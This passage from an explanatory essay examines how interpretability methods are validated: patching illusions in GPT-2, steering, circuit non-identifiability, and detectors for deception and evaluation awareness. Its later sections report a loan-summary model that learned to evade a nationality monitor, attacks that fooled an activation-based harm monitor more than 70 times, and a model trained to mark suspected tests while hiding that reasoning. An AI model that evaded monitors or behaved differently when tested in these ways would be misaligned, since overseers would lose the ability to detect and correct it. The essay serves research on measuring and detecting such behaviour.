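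Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads a signal about the order of the names. An MLP layer between these heads and the later ones (a block that processes each position in the text separately) seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying the signal in this layer, and for another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

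| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that can't affect later components. (For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted only the three heads that matter most for this task.) If the direction works as researchers suppose, removing this part should make no difference. Removing it made little difference in the residual stream, but in the MLP layer it eliminated most of the patch's effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the success of such a patch is very weak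 evidence about what the layer learned.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see these pathways as facts about the geometry of the network's representations, which a good method ought to find. They argue that under the test for illusions, even h<sub>3</sub> would count as one, although it is the value that the small network plainly uses. When they removed the disconnected part of the h<sub>3</sub> direction and patched along the rest, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

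That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than the original. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and if we rescale the remaining direction to that length, the output is 5 again. But rescaling doesn't make the test informative in the small network, because the combination of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> then passes too. The output depends on only one direction in the hidden values, so removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves that one direction. The test is informative in GPT-2, where later components read many directions, but it doesn't distinguish used from unused pathways in every network.

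Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction made the model give the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as finding nothing. They point out that if a model is almost undecided, at 50.5% to 49.5%, a trivial change can halve its preference. But GPT-2 strongly prefers one name on this task. Halving a logit difference of 3.5 reduces the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a few components with effects of this size would change the answer.

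The two sides disagree less on the main question than they seem to. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP layer might contain two signals that cancel out, though they think it unlikely that every layer in such a position does. Knowing about an idle pathway is also useful, because it shows what the network could do if something activated that pathway. But someone who wants to measure whether a model recognises a test needs to know what the model's activations do in ordinary runs. For that purpose, a patch that works only by activating an idle pathway is a false positive.

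The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In a larger version of GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and these too depended on their disconnected parts. Wu and colleagues fairly object that each direction was fitted and tested on the same pair of facts. Still, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along such directions is closely related to a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights. This helps explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that editing a fact can succeed in layers that don't seem to store it.

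### Pushing too hard

A cruder risk of steering is that a strong intervention can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. Almost any intervention that strong can change the model's behavior, so the change doesn't show that the model normally uses the steered representation to produce that behavior.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, propose using interventions to check researchers' labels. If a direction represents references to Paris, strengthening it should make the model mention Paris more. They tried this on four language models with ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, and 210 open-ended prompts, and had another model rate the text's coherence. The interventions worked for some topics and models but not others. They often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked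 better.

For several of the methods, they set the chosen feature to a multiple of the strongest feature in the activation, so at multiples above 1 it was stronger than any other feature. They accept that the result may be unlike any activation the model normally computes. They think such edits may still be principled, because the model's components add their outputs together and features seem to correspond roughly to directions. That is a reason to think adding a direction is the right kind of change, but it doesn't show that the model will respond sensibly however large the change is.

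An intervention can also succeed too easily to be good evidence of a representation. The best method for simple topics was usually the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it were the final one and reads off the tokens it makes most likely. To intervene on coffee, for example, this method pushes the activation towards whatever the last layer turns into the word "coffee". If the model then writes "coffee", that is hardly evidence that it had been representing coffee.

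Researchers can reduce the risk by measuring how much activations vary along a direction in ordinary text and checking that the effect appears within that range. Patching is safer than steering because it uses values from real runs, but it still carries some risk. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, combining two ordinary runs set h<sub>2</sub> to 2, although it is otherwise always 0.

### Maps that do the work themselves

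So far the searches have looked for a direction, which is a simple, linear way of mapping a variable to a network. Some features may not be linear, so it is tempting to allow more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on complexity, the test of causal abstraction becomes empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

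- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input gets lost.
- In every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches any such network perfectly under some reversible map. Roughly, this is because if each activation identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it whatever the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map can choose an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The match can therefore be perfect even if the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

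The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly any output.

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that researchers could find it, so Sutter and colleagues searched for such maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, their most complicated maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in networks with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names, which the two smallest models never learn. With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy was still 100% for untrained models of every size. This result goes further than the theorem because these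 networks don't solve the task at all.

Complicated maps also hid differences between layers. With linear maps, the variables in the first task were much harder to find in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seems to be evidence about where the network computes them. With complicated maps, the variables were almost equally easy to find in every layer.

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't formally explain why it should favour linear maps. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself. Requiring a linear map is justified only if there is independent reason to think that the feature is linear.

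A better reply is to test the map on new material. The complicated map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, apparently because it had learned about particular names rather than how the model handles names in general. Researchers can also run the same search on untrained networks, as with probes. Neither check solves the problem of idle pathways, however. Makelov and colleagues used a single direction in the MLP layer, and it still passed when they tested it on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

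The theorem matters less for interventions that involve little or no fitting. For example, copying an entire activation from one run to another involves no complicated map that could account for the result.

### Confidence guarantees

Even a well-designed intervention study covers a limited number of cases, and researchers often report a single average with no margin of error. They may also check the results as they come in and stop when the average looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a statistical method to address both problems.

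The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and chooses a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the output matched the prediction. If she fixes the number of tests n in advance and samples them at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 0.03. It no longer holds if she keeps checking and stops when she likes. A version that remains valid whenever she stops gives a margin of about 0.07 after 2,000 tests. Asiaee also uses a more elaborate version whose margin shrinks when the scores vary little.

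He applied these methods to sets of attention heads that supposedly choose between two names in GPT-2 Small. Thirteen of the model's 144 heads restored 97.2% of the effect on average. After 2,000 tests, the elaborate version had a margin of about 0.005. It needed 102 tests to establish that the share restored was at least 90%, while the simpler version needed 1,875. But three heads restored 96.4%, so even a precise high score is weak evidence that a set is the right one.

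The guarantee applies only to the stated interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He then swapped units between runs and checked whether the simplified network still agreed with the original. The best version agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A paper that reported only one of these figures would give readers a very different impression depending on which it chose.

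The choice of score matters too. Asiaee sets negative scores to zero, so a patch that restores the whole effect on half the prompts and pushes the model equally far the wrong way on the rest gets an average score of 0.5, even though its average effect is zero.

Asiaee says that his method deals with estimation, not with whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. Applied to Sutter and colleagues' untrained language models, it would presumably certify a nearly perfect match with an algorithm that those models can't carry out. The method is still useful because many reported differences between methods may be within the margin of error.

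### How much mechanism an intervention supplies

A successful, specific intervention within the normal range of activations is good evidence that a state has a causal role, but it shows little about how the state affects the model's behaviour. In the patching example, a researcher who restores 60% of the effect still doesn't know how the component computes which name was repeated, or how later components use that information.

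Researchers can start to answer those questions by intervening in many different places. Wu and colleagues searched for the signal about name order at successive points in GPT-2 Small. Interchange intervention accuracy was about 11% just before layer 8, 48% at the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% once their output had joined the residual stream. So the heads in that layer supply most of the signal. Each head scored 0% alone, and the two most important scored less than 20% together. Makelov and colleagues found that their residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Together these results give part of a mechanistic explanation by showing which components write the signal, where it travels and which components read it.

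Researchers also need some of this knowledge to trust the intervention. Makelov and colleagues could expose the idle pathway only because they knew which parts of an activation later components can read, and Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads that matter for the task. Makelov and colleagues didn't need to know how GPT-2 works in general, or even every step by which it chooses a name. But a researcher who knows nothing about what reads a direction can't easily tell whether she has changed a state the model uses or created a new one.

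## Whether a mechanistic explanation is unique

The mechanism requirement assumes that a mechanistic explanation exists and that competent researchers would find the same one. If two careful analyses of a model produced different explanations and there was no reason to prefer either, a measurement that relied on one of them would depend on who had done the analysis. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that can pass the tests researchers use to judge such explanations.

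### Counting explanations in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for every explanation of networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 or only the right input is 1. These algorithms always give the same output, but they compute different intermediate values.

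Researchers can start from the network, look for a circuit that does the task by itself, and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for the parts of the network that carry out each step. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, with a total of 159 ways to assign their steps to parts of the network.

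A hypothetical neuron shows how one circuit can have many interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes whether at least one input is on. If we count only activations above 1.5, it computes whether both are on. Either interpretation may fit, depending on how we interpret the neurons around it.

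Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started from algorithms. The numbers fell when a network was trained on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that explanations of language models, which do many tasks, will be less ambiguous. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

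### One model under many settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what this ambiguity would mean for compliance with the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how their high-risk systems work. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts using the same software on the same model would write compatible documents. The model was GPT-2 Small, and the task was choosing between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John.

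Finding a circuit involves many choices, and Mahale varied seven of them, including how to score connections, what to replace a removed signal with, how to measure success and how to word the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where it mostly lay (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it had (few, a moderate number or many). Mahale registered the plan before the main run, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

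Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a claim. In the rest, no circuit passed the chosen threshold. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the circuit had many components, mostly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it had few, mostly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined edges (the connections between components).

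The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations of settings, picked at random, give different claims. If n<sub>c</sub> of the N combinations give claim c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n<sub>c</sub>(n<sub>c</sub> − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose ten analysts study a model. Five place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. Of the 45 possible pairs of analysts, 14 agree (10 on "early", 3 on "late" and 1 on "middle") and 31 disagree. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is 31/45, or about 69%. If nine analysts had said "early" and one "late", the flip rate would have been 20%, the threshold Mahale set in advance for calling the claims unstable.

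The flip rate for GPT-2 Small was 73.2%. The measure of success made the most difference, but the flip rate was still 59.4% among analyses that used the same measure.

### How bad the disagreement is

These figures overstate the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, nearly a third of the model's edges. If a 10-edge circuit lay entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, the two would still share only 0.1% of their combined edges. Given the sizes Mahale reports, about 47% of pairs would have overlapped by less than 4% even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

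Circuit size also explains much of the conflict between claims about early and late layers. All circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the most common claim, and they account for 2,692 of its 3,107 cases. A large circuit with most of its components in early layers is compatible with a small one in late layers, because the small one might be the last few steps of the large one. The two most common claims therefore need not contradict each other, although Mahale says they do.

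When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on which layers they favoured, the flip rate was 27.1%. For random circuits of the same sizes, it was 38.2%, so the discovered circuits do reflect something about the model. Still, 27.1% is above the threshold, and it includes the two largest sizes, where every claim was the same. Without those sizes, the rate would be about 45%.

A more serious weakness is that many of these circuits do the task badly. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the claims came from circuits with only ten edges. A circuit that picks the right one of two names 51% of the time explains nothing, and few researchers would publish it. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore between failed explanations, although it is worrying that published methods accepted them. The study is also a single-author preprint on one model and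 one task. Mahale had planned to replicate it on a second model but had not done so by August 2026.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found instability in newer models too. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset, pairs of circuits shared 56% of their combined edges on average. They caution that this doesn't prove non-identifiability, because some of the variation may be noise that more data would remove. The circuits were also often poor, disagreeing with the full model on 44% of inputs on average.

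### Different circuits with the same function

One reply is that circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then the beginning of the series again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. In each model, the researchers extracted three circuits using words from each of four frequency bands and three using a mixture, for a total of 75.

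In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet each circuit did about as well on the words used to extract another circuit from its band as on the words used to extract it. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits were not specialised for that band. Adding them to the edges shared by all bands raised the largest model's accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others.

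In the four larger models, the edges that most bands shared gave nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. These edges involved attention heads that researchers already associated with copying. Some of these heads record which token came before each position, and others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The researchers also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same procedure correctly found differences in both structure and function in these networks, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

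The circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits from more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Even equal accuracy wouldn't prove that two circuits compute the answer in the same way, as the algorithms for XOR show. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to address this by swapping activations between inputs from different bands, and the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But they replaced the whole activation at the position where the model predicts the word, and in a late enough layer that activation carries the answer regardless of how the model computed it. The recurring copying heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism.

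Mahale argues that this reply doesn't work for the GPT-2 circuits. Two of those circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, hardly more than expected by chance given their accuracy. The smallest circuits probably agreed so little because they were close to guessing. The most accurate ones made their few mistakes on different prompts, which could happen even if they carried out the same computation imperfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues had better circuits, which kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

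### Multiple realisability

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different structures can produce it. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that an octopus could feel pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours, so pain can't be identical to a particular state of the human brain. Timekeeping is a simpler example, since a clock can use a pendulum or a quartz crystal.

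Multiple realisability is different from non-identifiability. Clocks are multiply realisable because different mechanisms can move their hands in the same way. A particular clock's mechanism is non-identifiable to someone who sees only the hands, but that is a limit on her evidence, and she could open the case to find out.

A single network can contain several mechanisms that compute the same function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) follows up an example from Goodfire's essay on readable neurons, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets, setting the neurons in each subset to the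 activations they have when the model answers only the first step.

Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the switch alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the results.

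If one researcher reports the first of two such subsets and another reports the second, they contradict each other only if each says that hers is the only one. A complete explanation would include both subsets. The same is true of some of the 85 XOR circuits, which are overlapping parts of one network. The number of circuits that pass a test is therefore a poor measure of how many incompatible explanations there are.

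Multiple realisability does not make a property less real. A network can encode a property even if many sets of weights could realise it, so Rajcic and Søgaard were wrong to infer otherwise about goals. Clocks can work with or without a pendulum, and two models could likewise recognise tests by quite different mechanisms. This is a reason not to define evaluation awareness by one mechanism.

If a representation can be realised in several ways, it is harder to measure, because an instrument may detect only one of them. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that made a model produce harmful text while a monitor classified its activations as harmless. They retrained the monitor after each successful attack, and more than 70 times they still found a new attack that worked. A researcher could have correctly explained how the monitor detected harmful text in ordinary cases and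 still been unable to rely on the monitor against these attacks.

### What valid explanations have in common

If many explanations fit, the real finding may be what they share. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a version of this idea to compare models. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make altered copies of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. If two models share an interpretation, it should not be possible to tell which model a copy came from by the similarity between activations. The score runs from 0, when similarity always identifies the source model, to 1, when it doesn't help identify it.

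They first tried networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. On the task with two names, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

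These results suggest that researchers can sometimes tell whether two models work in the same way without being able to say how either works. But Sun and Toneva needed a circuit for each language model to know which components they could alter. They took the circuits from earlier studies, and the scores might have changed if another analysis had produced different circuits.

The shared part is also more informative in some cases than in others. All the explanations of the XOR network include the fact that it computes XOR, which anyone could learn from its outputs. The shared copying heads in Pythia reveal much more about how the model works. In both cases, finding what is shared requires comparing several explanations, so this reply already relies on agreement between them.

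### Whether the criteria are too loose

Several explanations may also pass because the tests are too easy. The invented neuron with two readings counts how many inputs are on. It has two readings only because we insisted that it be a logic gate, as Méloux and colleagues did. Their test for circuits is also lenient, because running a circuit with everything else removed shows what it can do alone, not what it does in the intact network.

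Stricter tests do eliminate some candidate explanations. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, whereas zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons carry little information about the particular capital. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

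According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, whether an explanation is unique depends on what kinds of explanation researchers allow, which questions about the network the explanation must answer, and how they score the answers. Once they fix all three, which explanations do best is an objective matter, though several may tie. With probes, too many explanations usually fit because the allowed class is too broad, and the remedy is to narrow it. The arbitrary maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem are an extreme case. With circuits, the usual cause is that the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behavior, and the remedy is to ask more questions through more targeted interventions. Adding questions can reduce the number of explanations that answer all of them perfectly, but never increase it.

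Preferring simpler explanations does not always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. Sometimes the simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, so no general preference gives a reason to choose between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that in such cases researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit. That seems right, and it means a researcher who reports only one circuit should say how she ruled out the others.

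### Agreement among mechanistic analyses

Researchers find circuits with methods that have adjustable settings, so they can test a circuit as Regnault tested thermometers, by varying details that should not matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if circuits from at least 100 resampled datasets share more than 80% of their edges on average. Mahale proposes that companies file a claim only if a large enough share of defensible settings support it, and the loosest threshold considered is 80%. The most common claim about GPT-2 Small was supported by 41.1% of those settings.

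Mahale's rule is better in one respect, because it tests the claim rather than the edges. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model would fail the rule about edges, but the claim that the model copies with those two kinds of attention head might well pass Mahale's rule, since that claim doesn't require every edge to be stable.

Agreement among the settings of one program is still limited evidence, because they share code and approximations. For example, two analyses might both replace removed signals in a way that creates the same false effect. Researchers therefore need agreement among analyses to establish a mechanism, but they also need some knowledge of mechanisms to judge that agreement. As in the development of thermometers, they can start with coarse claims that hold across many variations, use them to design better tests, and then revise the claims.

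A defender of the mechanism requirement can accept all this and ask only for a mechanistic account that survives such tests. She can't reasonably demand the one true account before anything counts as measured. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists can measure a planet's orbit without choosing between them. But two explanations of a neural network that pass the same tests can make different predictions about new inputs. If they do, researchers have to find out which is right before relying on either for those inputs.

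## Validation without ground truth: deception and evaluation awareness

Ground truth is a label that researchers know to be right independently of the method they are testing. They have it when they give GPT-2 a new sentence about Mary and John, because the sentence determines the right name. They rarely have it for deception or evaluation awareness. They can often tell that a model's statement is false without knowing whether the model lied, made a mistake or played a character. Similarly, they know which prompts come from a test, but not whether the model noticed.

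### What counts as a deceptive example

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the lack of reliable labels is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts by an AI to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To score a detector, researchers need examples that are clearly deceptive and others that are clearly honest, and Smith and colleagues think nobody has enough of them.

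One reason is that behaviour can mislead without any strategy behind it. A stick insect's shape misleads birds. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but by instinct. Only the poker player deceives strategically, because she bluffs based on what she expects her opponent to believe and would stop if she thought he could see her cards. To tell such cases apart, researchers can change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

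The same question arises for a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues would guess a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further experiments.

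Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Chatbots have seldom deceived people spontaneously in experiments, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent and the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

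In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, which counts as deception under the test's labelling rule. But it often then explained that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan. The wrong letter was therefore probably not meant to deceive him, although it could have been a poor attempt at deception.

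A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and then count a contradictory statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing nearly always made it drop the MASK characters. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, and they doubt that it was only following instructions, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. But a model that was only following instructions would also treat the two prompts differently, since only the instruction to pretend implies that it has another identity to return to. The case is therefore ambiguous, which supports their wider argument.

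All these problems come from how we infer beliefs. If we know what someone wants and see what she does, we can often work out what she believes. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, and in an ordinary conversation the only behavior we can observe is more statements.

### Five ways round the problem

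Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find them useful but insufficient. Researchers could look for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing the opposite, whatever its motive. Known falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic lies, but researchers still need to know what the model believes. It is also unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as one. A model can also mislead people with true statements, as one may have done in the loan summaries. Smith and colleagues suggest questioning the model afterwards and checking whether it believes its own answers, but this works only if the questioner knows what to ask.

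Written reasoning is a better source of labels, because a model that writes down a plan to deceive someone leaves little doubt about its intent. However, every example labelled deceptive would then contain talk of deception, so a detector that only recognised such talk would get a perfect score. Any deception that the model didn't write about would be labelled honest. The models that Smith and colleagues discuss seemed to need written reasoning for complicated plans, but later models may not.

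Researchers could instead give a model a known belief by training it on documents that treat the belief as true, and then train it to deny that belief. Slocum and colleagues found that training on such documents does not always instil the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. To check whether it worked, researchers have to find out what the model believes, which was the original problem and gets harder the better the model hides its belief.

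Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that act, for instance by running code, because a model's actions can contradict its statements in a way that other statements cannot. But natural cases have many possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them. The remaining option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope it also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody could show that it did without examples of strategic deception, so a company would have little justification for delaying a release because of the detector's readings.

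Even with perfect labels, a detector that reads activations might not work, because a model's lies might have no common internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, only because its search rated each one the best move. An opponent can still notice the pattern and prepare for it. If deception in language models were like this, researchers could measure a model's tendency to deceive from its behaviour, but a probe trained on some of its lies might miss the rest.

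### Honest text that sets off deception probes

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception and self-preservation. They took two deception probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and tested them on text they considered honest. The probes often classified it as deceptive. In these examples, the model was being sarcastic, playing a medieval peasant with mistaken ideas about the world, answering a user who had asked for wrong answers only, translating someone else's lie, or reciting one as an actor rehearsing a scene.

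Whether these readings are mistakes depends on what the probes are supposed to detect. If the target is an intention to deceive, the readings show a failure of discriminant validity. If the target is known falsehoods, some of the readings may be correct, since a model that gives wrong answers on request presumably knows they are wrong.

Having people check the labels does not solve this, because raters can agree on a label even when none of them has enough information to justify it. DeceptionBench, another benchmark, reports 97.1% agreement with human raters, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the necessary ground truth.

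### A model that marks its tests

Researchers who can't find labelled cases can try to make them. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known property, so that they can test methods for detecting it. Donnelly and colleagues turned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, into a model organism for evaluation awareness. They trained it to include a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believes it is being tested, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign is meant to show, for each prompt, whether the model recognised a test.

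They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They built all their detectors on the original Qwen, so that none could learn what the sign meant. Four of their ten linear probes came from comparing prompts that announce a test with prompts that announce ordinary use. They trained the other six on the original model's reasoning, which another model had labelled by whether it mentioned being tested.

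The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely by replacing the later layers with an average of their effects. Donnelly and colleagues used it to produce 22 readouts from how strongly an activation favoured words about evaluation, words about deployment and control words. They also gave activations to an activation oracle and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

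The table gives the AUC for the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model began reasoning. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
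| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These medians are too high because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best versions using the same scores. BBH is also a poor test because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the format. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562. On Triggers, no method did significantly better than guessing. The oracle's special training added little, since the original Qwen reached a median of 0.580 when asked the same questions about the activations.

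One of the probes had a median of only 0.485, yet its direction was the most effective for steering. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, steering towards evaluation along this direction raised the sign's frequency from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering away lowered it to 0.2%. The direction therefore has a causal role, even though the probe's readings don't measure what the sign records. Gupta and colleagues describe the same discrepancy in other work, where the best direction for predicting a behaviour is not the best one for controlling it.

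### Whether the sign is ground truth

The detectors' scores are informative about evaluation awareness only if the sign itself is informative about it. The next table shows how often the sign appeared when the prompt said that the model belonged to a family of models that use it. In the last three columns, the prompt also described the situation.

| Prompts | No description | "An evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
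|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The best evidence that the section sign reflects how the model represents its situation is that the sign almost vanished when the prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation. A model that had only learned to put the sign after exam questions would have kept doing so. But the model could also be following a rule about the word "evaluation" in its instructions, without representing its situation at all. When the prompt said "deployment" instead, the model still marked 98.3% of the exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues reply, reasonably, that someone can test a model that is already deployed.

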